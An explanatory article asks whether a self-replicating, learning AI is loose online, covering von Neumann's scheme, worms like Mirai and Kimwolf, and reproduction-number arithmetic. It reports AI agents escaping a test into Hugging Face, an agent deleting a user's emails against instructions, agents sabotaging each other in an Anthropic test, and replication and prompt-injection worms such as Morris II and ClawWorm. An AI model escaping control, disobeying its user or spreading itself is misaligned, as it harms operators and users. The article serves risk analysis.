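# Does a self-replicating, self-learning AI already exist on the internet?

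## What the claim says and who makes it

A self-replicating AI is a program that causes working copies of itself to run on other computers, where each copy can do the same. Researchers have worried about the idea for years, and the largest AI companies count it among the most serious risks of their own models. A bolder claim has also spread that such a program already exists and is running on the internet with nobody in control of it.

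The strongest version of the claim is that one AI program now meets four conditions at once: it copies itself from machine to machine, it learns and improves as it spreads, no person or company directs it or could switch it off, and it is running on real machines outside a test.

If any one of these elements is missing, the claim is either unremarkable or about something else. Software that learns and acts on its own but never copies itself stays on known machines, and their owners can turn them off. Software that copies itself without learning is an ordinary computer worm, and worms have spread over networks for decades. If an operator directs the copies, that operator has committed a crime. And if the copying happened only on a laboratory network, the result concerns what AI can do, not whether such an AI already exists on the internet.

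A program can easily meet one or two of the conditions. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video on a streaming site, learns from what viewers watch, but it stays on its company's servers. Automated trading programs buy and sell without anyone approving each order, but a firm runs them and can halt them. The internet as a whole contains a lot of copying, learning and unsupervised action, which may be why many people find it plausible that it is somehow "alive". But these properties are spread across different programs, and none of those programs has them all.

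### Models, agents and operators

Some of the confusion comes from the word "AI", which people use for several things that differ in how hard they are to copy.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model gives useful output. Copying the model means copying this file. In a replication test by Palisade Research, an American research group, the file was about 119 gigabytes, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026). Some models are much larger, such as GLM-5.2, which is over a terabyte according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (2026).

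The file does nothing until a computer runs it. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it needs memory and computing power, so a copy on a machine too weak to run it doesn't work. Tom's Hardware reports that when the AI company Anthropic spread a mid-sized model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or a piece of one, so each token took about two and a half seconds.

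Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it or switch it off. Its safeguards are also weak protection, because almost any published method for removing them works, according to Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026). Many private computers hold copies of open-weight models because people downloaded them, which is not self-replication.

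A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, a developer adds a harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The model and harness together form an AI agent, which runs in a loop so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. Agents complicate the question of what a self-replicating AI has to copy. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that a few small text files define an agent of the OpenClaw type, which an open-source framework runs by calling on a language model. Such an agent could reproduce by copying only those files, which is much easier than moving the weights of a leading model, but the new copy would still need a model that somebody else is running.

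A program's operator is the person or organisation that directs it, maintains it or can stop it. An agent that works for days without human instruction still has an operator if somebody could shut it down.

### Statements that an AI is loose

The most prominent recent statement came from Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States, and outages also hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. The following Monday, Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed man in the technology industry blamed "SI", short for superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the remark in Fortune under the headline *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, which many readers will have taken literally.

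Tangermann's *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (2026) quotes Mullin's actual remarks at length. He relayed his contact's theory that companies had installed programs that write code and repair themselves, and that each repair disturbed older systems that could not keep pace. Mullin compared this to a change order on a house, where one alteration forces others. The theory does not involve programs that copy themselves. Mullin also said he was 98 percent certain the country was not seeing a cyberattack, as The New Republic reported in *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* (2026).

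Little evidence supports the theory. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), the first investigations attributed the incidents to a router installation at the FAA, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Neither officials nor the companies have reported evidence of malicious AI. Suspicion lingers partly because the FAA had launched an AI system for managing airspace three days before the ground stop, though senior officials deny any connection, as The New Republic notes.

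AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, published the same month, makes a more careful version of the claim and treats the software itself as the intruder. Its main example is a real incident from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without any human telling them to. The incident is serious evidence of unsupervised action, but breaking into a platform does not amount to self-replication. OpenAI was also running the agents throughout, although it failed to notice for days what they were doing. "Answers to no one" is too strong because the company can turn the software off.

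Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet for exposed LLMs to hijack*, took the name "Skynet" from the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He summarizes the incident more soberly, as a malicious agent recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation, which earns cryptocurrency with hijacked resources. Taking over models that other people left exposed is different from reproducing, and someone presumably collects the money.

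### Headlines about laboratory results

Other versions of the claim start from an experiment but obscure its laboratory setting. Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* describes tests at Fudan University in Shanghai, in which open-weight models copied themselves in a high share of trials. The line under the headline mentions university tests, but the headline places the event on the reader's own computer, and "learned" suggests that a program there has developed a new behavior. Researchers had found what existing models could do when given the task, and nothing had changed on anyone's computer.

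The Palisade test was reported in a similar way. It led to the statement that autonomous AI self-replication "is no longer hypothetical", which Euronews (2026) put at the top of its report. The statement is fair as a description of capability, but a reader who stops there can easily conclude that a model escaped. Euronews also reported that the researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, and Live Science added that the researchers had instructed the models to replicate and supplied the tools.

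The word "learn" is also ambiguous. One researcher told Scientific American that a prototype worm was especially dangerous "because this is AI powered, it can learn", in contrast to older worms, which only follow their designer's instructions. But adjusting an attack to each new machine counts as learning only if something carries over to the next copy. This worm also existed only in an isolated virtual environment, so even if it meets the other conditions, it fails the condition that the program is running now outside a test.

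### Krueger's "rogue AI" and Amodei's botnet

Two statements by people with expertise in AI often appear as support for the claim, and neither asserts it.

David Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In March 2026 he published *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary whose title sounds like the claim. Krueger (2026) bases his case on three incidents. An agent published an article attacking a software engineer who had rejected its code. An agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk while she told it to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power from the system it ran on to mine cryptocurrency.

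Krueger, then, uses "rogue" to mean disobedient. In that sense his title is defensible, at least for Yue's agent, which broke an explicit instruction to wait for her approval. But a disobedient agent can still have an operator, and Yue stopped hers by doing what Krueger calls "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug". By his account, none of the three agents copied itself. His inference that three incidents in three weeks form a pattern is weaker than it looks, because he does not say how many agents were in use in those weeks. He does note, however, that AI developers have no duty to report such incidents, so the known ones may be a small part of the total.

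In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed the Hugging Face break-in and imagined a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults. He wrote, in a sentence that IBTimes UK quotes, that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to seize the whole internet through "a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of compromised devices that take orders from an operator; in Amodei's scenario the agents themselves would presumably be the operator. His forecast covers about March to September 2027 and is about what a swarm could do, not whether one will do it. It suggests that he did not think agents had this ability when he wrote the essay, so it is not evidence that the botnet already exists.

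### What informed people say exists now

In a more detailed report on 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic estimated that small models might be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026. Financial Express, in *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* (2026), paraphrased the company as saying that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today. Gulf News (2026) paraphrased it as stressing that its experiments had not demonstrated such a system spreading across real household devices.

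These statements differ in scope. The Gulf News version is about Anthropic's own experiments, which the company is well placed to describe. The Financial Express version is about the whole internet, which no company can inspect, so it can safely mean only that Anthropic knows of no case. It still carries some weight, because Anthropic had more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration" in the report, according to Global News in *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), but a company suspected of overselling a threat gains little by saying that it has not yet arrived.

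Outside specialists disagree with Anthropic about when the threat would arrive and how new it would be, but those who commented on its report also described it as still to come. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, told Engadget that he thinks self-replicating models are real and "in the future". He doubts that Anthropic's set-up counts as self-replicating, because it split models across several devices instead of installing a complete copy on each. Canal would have said that the time to worry seriously was about the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would not give a date and told Global News that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

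Incidents outside the laboratory have made these answers less reassuring than they would have been a year earlier. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Such cases show that the barriers between a test and the internet can fail. They make a future escape more plausible and are also some evidence about whether one has already happened, though it is hard to say how much.

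### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its odds form is the most convenient one here:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, before the evidence comes in. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

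An example with invented numbers shows how much the November outages could raise the odds that a self-replicating AI is loose. Someone starts with odds of 1 to 1,000. They put the chance of such a run of outages at 0.5 if an AI is loose, and at 0.1 if none is, since ordinary faults could also produce one. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so the odds rise to 5 to 1,000, or 1 to 200, which is a probability of about 0.5 percent. The outages count as evidence for the hypothesis, but it remains very improbable.

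Investigators then trace the failures to a router, a software bug and a lack of capacity. Suppose that, given the outages, such findings are a tenth as likely if an AI is loose as if none is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, and the odds fall to 1 to 2,000, lower than before the first outage. How alarming an event is does not affect the odds. An event that is equally likely with or without a self-replicating AI has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

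## What it means for software to copy itself

Software copies itself when it carries out the copying. An app store sends out millions of copies of a game, but the game isn't copying itself, because the store makes the copies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself in the 1940s, decades before the first computer virus. His scheme is also a good guide to the harder question of what an AI agent would have to copy.

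### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to need a complete plan of itself. But the plan is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, von Neumann avoided this regress by dividing the machine into three parts. The *description* is a passive list of building instructions. The *constructor* reads any description and builds whatever it specifies. The *copier* duplicates any description without interpreting it.

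Write A for the constructor, B for the copier and d(X) for the description of a machine X. The complete self-copying machine is then

A + B + d(A + B)

and it reproduces in two steps. The constructor reads d(A + B) and builds a new constructor and a new copier. The copier then duplicates d(A + B) and adds the duplicate to the new machine, which is now identical to the old one. The description covers A and B but leaves itself out, and this stops the regress. The machine uses it twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to duplicate. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, although von Neumann gave his lectures four years before Watson and Crick published its structure.

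The machine can also carry extra equipment, D, that plays no part in reproduction. It then has the form A + B + D + d(A + B + D). If a copying error changes the part of the description that covers D, the offspring has different equipment and passes the difference on. An error in the part that covers A or B will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann cared about this because he wanted to know how machines could evolve and become more complex.

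John von Neumann designed his self-copying machine on an imaginary grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first complete working version in 1995, using slightly extended rules. Its body took up 6,329 cells and its description took up 145,315. It needed about 63 billion steps to make one copy.

### A program that prints itself

The smallest examples of the scheme are programs whose only output is their own text. Douglas Hofstadter named them quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the programming language Python, two lines are enough:

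```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. This text is the description, a template for both lines with a gap (`%r`) where the text itself belongs. The second line uses `s` as both the template and the data that goes into it. It fills the gap with the text, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is the same two lines. A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that every general-purpose programming language allows such programs.

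A quine doesn't replicate on its own, because its output is only text until someone runs it. Most real self-copying programs don't need the quine's trick, because their code is already in a file. They can duplicate that file with a command that every operating system has and then start the duplicate, so the operating system serves as the copier and most of the constructor.

### Cohen's definition of a computer virus

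In 1984 Fred Cohen, then at the University of Southern California, defined a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. When a user starts the infected program, called the host, the virus runs too. A worm needs no host program, but the copying part of Cohen's definition applies to it too.

Cohen allowed for evolved copies. A definition that required identical copies would exclude the many viruses that alter their own code from one copy to the next to escape antivirus software. His later mathematical version therefore applies to a set of programs. A set V is viral on a machine M if, for every program v in V, running v on M writes some program v′ from V to another place in memory. The copy v′ may differ from v, but because it also belongs to V, it can produce another copy in turn.

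The definition includes the machine M because code that spreads on one kind of computer may do nothing on another. Whether a program copies itself therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its code. But on a machine that duplicates every file it receives, even a shopping list would count as a virus. To exclude such cases, a definition has to require that the program does some of the copying when it runs.

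Cohen also proved that no program can identify every possible virus without error. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the answer is "not a virus" and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong. Defenders can still recognize particular viruses.

### Copying without intelligence

Self-copying doesn't require intelligence. Misfolded proteins called prions reproduce by converting normal proteins to their own shape. Richard Skrenta was in ninth grade when he wrote Elk Cloner, a virus that spread between Apple computers on floppy disks in 1982. The CIH virus of the 1990s was about one kilobyte long, roughly the length of a short email. If a security team finds a program that copies itself, the copying is hardly any evidence of AI, because ordinary malware does the same every day.

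Intelligence can, however, affect which machines the copies reach. Older worms such as WannaCry relied on flaws their makers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws stopped them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm that works out a separate attack for each target. It runs open-weight models on the machines it has compromised, using their computing power.

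### Copying the weights

An ordinary worm is one small program, so there is little doubt about what its "self" is. The parts of an AI agent are often on different computers. The weights may be in a company's data center, the harness on a rented server, and the instructions and memories in a few text files. "The agent copied itself" could mean that it copied any of these parts, with very different consequences depending on which.

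A copy of the weights comes closest to what most people imagine. In a test by Palisade Research, an agent broke into a vulnerable computer and set up an inference server, which runs a model and answers requests, along with a copy of its own harness and prompt. A successful replica could then repeat the process on a new target. Such a copy doesn't depend on an AI company, but most devices on the internet are too weak to run a large model.

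Von Neumann's distinction between the two uses of a description also applies to a model's weights. They are passive data while the agent transfers the file, and they determine the copy's behavior once the new computer runs them. A model can't output its own weights, so the agent has to copy the file with an ordinary command, which requires access to the file. An agent that sends its requests to a model on a company's servers doesn't have that access and would have to steal the weights first.

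### Personality self-replicators

Such an agent could still copy the part of itself that it controls, its text files. *Personality self-replicators* focuses on these files, which come to about 50 kilobytes for an OpenClaw agent. The essay estimates a total of around one megabyte even with a long history attached. That is a millionth of the size of a one-terabyte model, and a slow home connection could upload it in about a second. The agent doesn't need to copy the harness, because anyone can download it.

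In the essay's example, a user called Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a cloud service. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, installs the public OpenClaw software, adds its own personality files and starts a second agent with the same character and aims.

The mechanics are plausible, since installing software on a server is routine for current agents. The example is less convincing about whether the new agent could copy itself in turn. BobClaw could act because it had Alice's login, and the new agent would need that login or another way to get a server. The essay suggests that agents could use free hosting, or money they earn or obtain by fraud, but acknowledges that many of the experiments with self-funding agents fail. A copy that can't get a server or pay for a model can't make further copies.

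It seems reasonable to call the new agent a copy of BobClaw, even though BobClaw hasn't copied the model it runs on. Every replicator relies on something in its surroundings. A biological virus uses the machinery of the cell it infects, and a computer virus uses the operating system. BobClaw's files distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents, and its successors inherit those files, including any changes made to them, such as a line the agent has added.

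Dependence on a rented model matters more for how easily someone can stop the copies. If they all use one company's model, the company can cut them off at once. But according to the essay, an agent could switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, although in early 2026 only the most advanced models could sustain long tasks. That restriction has probably weakened since then. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed a long sequence of installations in Anthropic's October test.

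According to the essay, personality self-replicators are less dangerous than copies of the weights but likely to appear sooner. It compares them to computer viruses, which do damage without threatening civilization. It also credits earlier work by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose RepliBench tests the skills needed for replication and already covered agents that only call a rented model. One RepliBench task, "Recursive Replication", measures whether an agent can create and deploy copies of itself.

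### Texts that agents pass on

A text can also spread from agent to agent while the agents stay where they are. The best-known early demonstration is Morris II, which Ben Nassi and two colleagues built in 2024 and named after the Morris worm of 1988. They tested it on AI email assistants in a laboratory. The text arrives in an email, and the assistant stores it with the rest of the mailbox. When the assistant later drafts a reply, it looks up old messages and passes the text to its model. The text contains an instruction to copy it into the reply and include something harmful, such as private data from the mailbox. The recipient's assistant stores that reply, and the cycle can repeat.

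The method works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and can treat one as the other. Morris II is in effect a quine in plain English. The model follows the text as an instruction and also reproduces it as data.

*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active instances. The attack starts with a single message. OpenClaw agents are more promising hosts than an email assistant because they keep a lasting configuration, have permission to use tools, and send messages across several platforms. Hostile text saved in an agent's configuration becomes part of the files that define the agent, so a spreading text can't always be clearly distinguished from a spreading personality.

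In the simple case, though, the text spreads to AI assistants that already exist and doesn't create new ones. "AI worm" is a fair name for such a text, but it can mislead readers into thinking that the agents are reproducing.

### Hard cases

Many online services run on cloud platforms that start more instances of a program when traffic rises. The platform's scaling software makes each instance from a stored image, following a rule the owner set. The instances only handle requests and can't start others, so the program isn't copying itself. It would be if it had permission to order new servers and gave each one the same code and permission. Such self-copying would be legitimate, and the owner could cap the number of servers or close the account.

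A user who downloads an open-weight model gets a complete copy of the weights, but the model did not make that copy, and the copy can't produce another unless somebody connects it to tools. The Elk Cloner virus also needed people to carry floppy disks between computers, but it copied itself onto those disks without their knowledge.

A model that installs a different model is harder to classify. In Anthropic's October test, according to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 set up inference on a series of emulated devices that were too weak to run it. It stayed on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninetieth as many parameters, so it did not copy itself. The Llama copies presumably could not have spread further without GLM-5.2, because no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unaided. The result resembles a personality self-replicator, in that the agent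 moves from device to device while the model directing it runs elsewhere.

Palisade Research also had closed models install Qwen, an open-weight model that sometimes managed to replicate by itself. A closed model that installs Qwen has not copied itself, but it may have started a line of self-copying Qwen agents if the installed model is capable enough.

Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, told Engadget that a real AI botnet might work more like a dropper, a type of malware that gains a foothold on a device and installs other code. In his version, each compromised device would receive a small client that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Only the client gets copied. A client that only receives orders can't make another. If it can also install itself on the next device, it is an ordinary worm under remote direction, and the AI still hasn't copied itself. Malware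 can also divide the work, as in the Mirai botnet, where infected devices looked for new victims and a separate server installed the program on them. The network as a whole then grows only while the server is running.

The last case comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). After seeing a similar conflict in real use, the researchers asked three instances of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents came to assume that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

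The researchers ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled, while 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic describes the agents' weapons as "self-replicating malware", but none of the examples in the report shows a script copying itself. A script that kills rival processes in a loop repeats an action without producing a new script. One Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its script a new random name each time it deployed it, but the agent would be making those copies. Scripts not included in the examples may have copied themselves. Even then, the scripts would have replicated, not the agents that wrote them, just as a person who writes a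 virus doesn't reproduce when the virus does.

### A working definition

A program copies itself in a given environment if it meets three requirements:

1. Running the program makes the copy and sets it up to run. No person or separate program makes the copy for it.
2. The copy keeps the part of the original that makes copies, although it may differ in other ways.
3. The copy can make a further copy in the same way, in the place where it has landed and with the resources it has there.

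A text like Morris II runs when a model acts on it. A program can meet the definition whether or not a person told it to start copying. BobClaw would count as having copied itself even though Alice asked it to. Her request bears on a different question, which is whether the program acts without an operator.

For an AI system, we also have to specify what was copied. A self-replicating AI's copies must include either the weights or the files that make up an agent. A text or a small client that spreads by itself meets the definition, but it isn't an AI that copies itself. The third requirement, that the copying continues, takes two generations to establish. If agent A installs agent B, B may never make a copy of its own. We have seen the copying continue only when B installs agent C without A's help.

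## How worms and botnets spread, and who runs them

Worms have copied themselves across networks for more than fifty years without any AI, and some kept spreading after nobody could control them any longer. People usually run botnets as businesses, renting out the infected machines or using them in attacks.

### Creeper and the Morris worm

Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper in 1971. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, without multiplying, and printed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote an experimental version that left a copy of itself on each computer it visited, and then a program called Reaper that found the copies and deleted them.

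Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. It got into computers by guessing weak passwords and using flaws in common programs, including one that handled email. Morris wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing itself. Administrators could have kept the worm out by faking a copy, so Morris made it install itself anyway one time in seven.

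Morris had underestimated how often copies of the worm would try to infect the same computer. With a one-in-seven chance of adding another copy each time, 70 attempts add about ten, and many computers slowed to a halt under the load. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so congested that the instructions arrived too late to help.

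After releasing the worm, Morris could not control it or call it back. It copied itself, acted without an operator and ran on real machines outside a test, so a program had met three of the four conditions by 1988. It did not meet the fourth, learning, because the last copy used the same methods as the first. Morris was still responsible for the worm as its author, and a jury convicted him in 1990.

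### How Mirai spread

Mirai was a botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that appeared in 2016. Its operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months and described a cycle of five stages:

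1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses. Mirai's authors had written the scanning code and a list of addresses to avoid.
2. When another device answered, the infected one tried ten combinations of username and password, picked at random from 62 that the authors had listed. Many owners had never changed the login set at the factory.
3. If a combination worked, the infected device sent the address and login to a report server, which the operator had set up.
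4. The operator's loader, a separate program, logged in to the new device, identified its system and installed the matching version of Mirai.
5. The new copy shut down rival malware and started scanning. It also waited for orders from the command server, the machine from which an operator sends orders to a botnet. The operator, or a paying customer, chose whom to attack.

The malware spread without anyone approving each infection, but people wrote the code, ran the servers and picked the targets. Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai "worm-like", which seems right, since infected devices relied on a loader to make the copies.

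To count infections, the team monitored 4.7 million internet addresses that received Mirai's random requests. The requests were easy to recognize because one number in each, which is normally random, always matched the address the request was sent to. The team found 116.2 billion such matches, compared with about 86 expected by chance. The requests came from 55.4 million addresses, about ninety times the largest number of devices infected at once, because internet providers keep giving customers new addresses. The team therefore counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour.

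Mirai started from a single server on 1 August 2016. In the first hours it doubled every 76 minutes, according to Bursztein in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in 20 hours and then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* reported that the number reached about 600,000 at the end of November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

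Mirai's three creators built it for petty reasons. Two of them ran a company that sold DDoS protection to owners of *Minecraft* servers. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the company launched the attacks that it then offered to stop. All three men pleaded guilty.

They had published Mirai's source code on 30 September 2016, and other people soon used it to run their own botnets. One of them, Daniel Kaye, changed Mirai to attack a different kind of router. In November 2016 his version knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline. According to Bursztein, Kaye told a German court that he had only wanted to control the routers. Morris had also misjudged his own program, but he was not running it after its release, as Kaye was.

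### The reproduction number

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. For a simple worm,

R = attempts per hour × share of targets vulnerable × success rate × hours before removal

Suppose that each copy tries 200 addresses an hour, that one address in 10,000 belongs to a vulnerable device, that half the attacks on vulnerable devices succeed, and that a copy lasts 100 hours on average. Then

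R = 200 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 100 = 1

R is the average number of new copies that each copy of a worm makes before it disappears. The worm's population grows if R is above 1, stays the same size if R is 1, and shrinks if R is below 1.

If copies last 300 hours, R rises to 3. The speed of growth depends on the difference between new copies and removals. Each copy makes 200 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.01 new copies an hour. If removals happen at random, a copy that lasts 300 hours on average has a 1 in 300 chance of removal in any hour. The population therefore grows by 0.01 − 1/300, or about 0.67 percent, an hour, and the time it takes to double is

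ln 2 / (0.01 − 1/300) ≈ 104 hours

where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. Mirai's early doubling time of 76 minutes works out at growth of about 73 percent an hour.

Patching reduces the share of targets that are vulnerable, and R falls in proportion. If R starts at 3, it drops below 1 once owners have patched more than two-thirds of the vulnerable devices, so defenders can stop a worm without patching every device. The table shows this for the example.

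| Average life of a copy | Vulnerable devices patched | R | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | none | 1 | stays the same |
| 300 hours | none | 3 | doubles every 104 hours |
| 300 hours | half | 1.5 | doubles every 416 hours |
| 300 hours | four-fifths | 0.6 | halves every 520 hours |

Even with four-fifths of the devices patched, the worm takes about three weeks to shrink by half, because patches only prevent new infections and existing copies remain until somebody removes them. Removing copies without patching leaves devices open to reinfection. Restarting a device cleared Mirai, for example, but the factory password still worked, so another infected device could soon find and reinfect it.

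The formula applies best to the early spread, when nearly all vulnerable devices are still uninfected. Later, copies increasingly find devices that already have the worm, so growth slows. Mirai could not have kept doubling every 76 minutes, because one more day at that rate would have given it more infected devices than there are addresses in the range it scanned.

If an AI carries its own weights, a device is vulnerable only if it can also run the model. This lowers R, probably by a lot. But a worm driven by a language model, like the one Guan and colleagues built, can look for a different flaw on each target, so more devices are vulnerable and patching any single flaw reduces R by less.

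### Kimwolf

Kimwolf, the most prominent recent botnet, grew in a way this formula does not describe. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that it infected more than two million devices. Journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2026), reports that two-thirds of them were Android TV boxes, which are cheap devices for streaming video.

The operators reached these boxes through residential proxy services, which let customers route traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from an ordinary household. The people in that household often don't know that an app or TV box has enrolled them. The services were supposed to keep customers away from the other devices in the home, but several failed to. Kimwolf's operators went in through the enrolled device and searched for others that accepted commands without a password. Many TV boxes did,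 because they shipped with a diagnostic feature switched on.

Synthient's description suggests that the scanning and installation ran from the operators' own servers. If so, infected TV boxes did not infect one another, and Kimwolf hardly copied itself. This would also explain how fast it recovered when somebody took down its control servers. Its operators could search the same homes again, whereas a worm that has lost nearly all its copies must grow back from the few that remain. Benjamin Brundage, Synthient's founder, told Krebs on Security that he had watched Kimwolf go from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

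The Chinese security company XLab began tracking Kimwolf on 24 October 2025. Infected devices were then looking up the domain of its control servers so often that it ranked above Google's on a list of the most requested domains. Finding out how the devices became infected was harder than noticing the botnet. Brundage, then an undergraduate at the Rochester Institute of Technology, used honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract and record intruders. On 1 December one of them captured the commands the operators used to install the malware. He also bought several of the TV boxes and found that new infections matched the home internet addresses that IPIDEA, a large proxy service, offered for rent.

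Brundage warned eleven proxy providers on 17 December, and IPIDEA fixed the vulnerability by 28 December. He published his findings on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets then copied its method, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026).

Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary because researchers see IP addresses more easily than devices. Synthient observed about 12 million IP addresses a week from the botnet's two million devices. XLab estimated at least 1.8 million devices, and Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports more than one million.

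The operators made money by renting out the botnet for DDoS attacks, selling access to the victims' home connections for as little as $1,400 a month, and charging to install other companies' software on infected devices. Proxy sellers profited too. Some specialized in Kimwolf connections, and Synthient says several larger providers mixed them in with their own. IPIDEA denied any link to the related botnet Aisuru, and Synthient says IPIDEA was not involved with Kimwolf's operators.

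On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers that controlled Kimwolf and three other botnets. Together the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). The charges he faces in Canada and the United States are not proof of guilt, but the sales and the customers leave little doubt that somebody was running the botnet.

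### What a command server reveals

Infected devices need to find their command server, so the malware usually contains its address or a method for working it out. Investigators who capture a copy can extract the address and contact the server while posing as an infected device. The internet company Akamai did this with Mirai and recorded 64,000 attack orders from 484 servers. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped the repeated orders and counted 15,194 separate attacks.

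The orders give clues about who sent them. Many of Mirai's targets were game servers, which suggested that its operators were involved in disputes between gamers. Another group of command servers mostly targeted the Liberian telecom company Lonestar Cell and shared no equipment with the original botnet, so the researchers concluded that someone else ran it. Kaye later confessed that a rival Liberian provider had paid him $10,000 for the attacks.

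A command server is evidence that someone or something is directing a botnet, and it gives the police a place to look for the person responsible. Somebody has to register the domain, rent the server and pay for both. In the Kimwolf case, investigators say they linked the suspect to the botnet through internet addresses, online accounts, payments and messages. Without such links, a command server would not rule out an AI agent sending the orders.

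The absence of a command server is weak evidence that nobody controls a botnet. Sality, which had been running since 2003, was a peer-to-peer botnet, so its operator could give orders without a central server because the infected computers passed commands directly to one another. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, published when the authorities acted against the botnet in September 2026, describes the computers as "controlled by the Sality operator".

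### Worms without their authors

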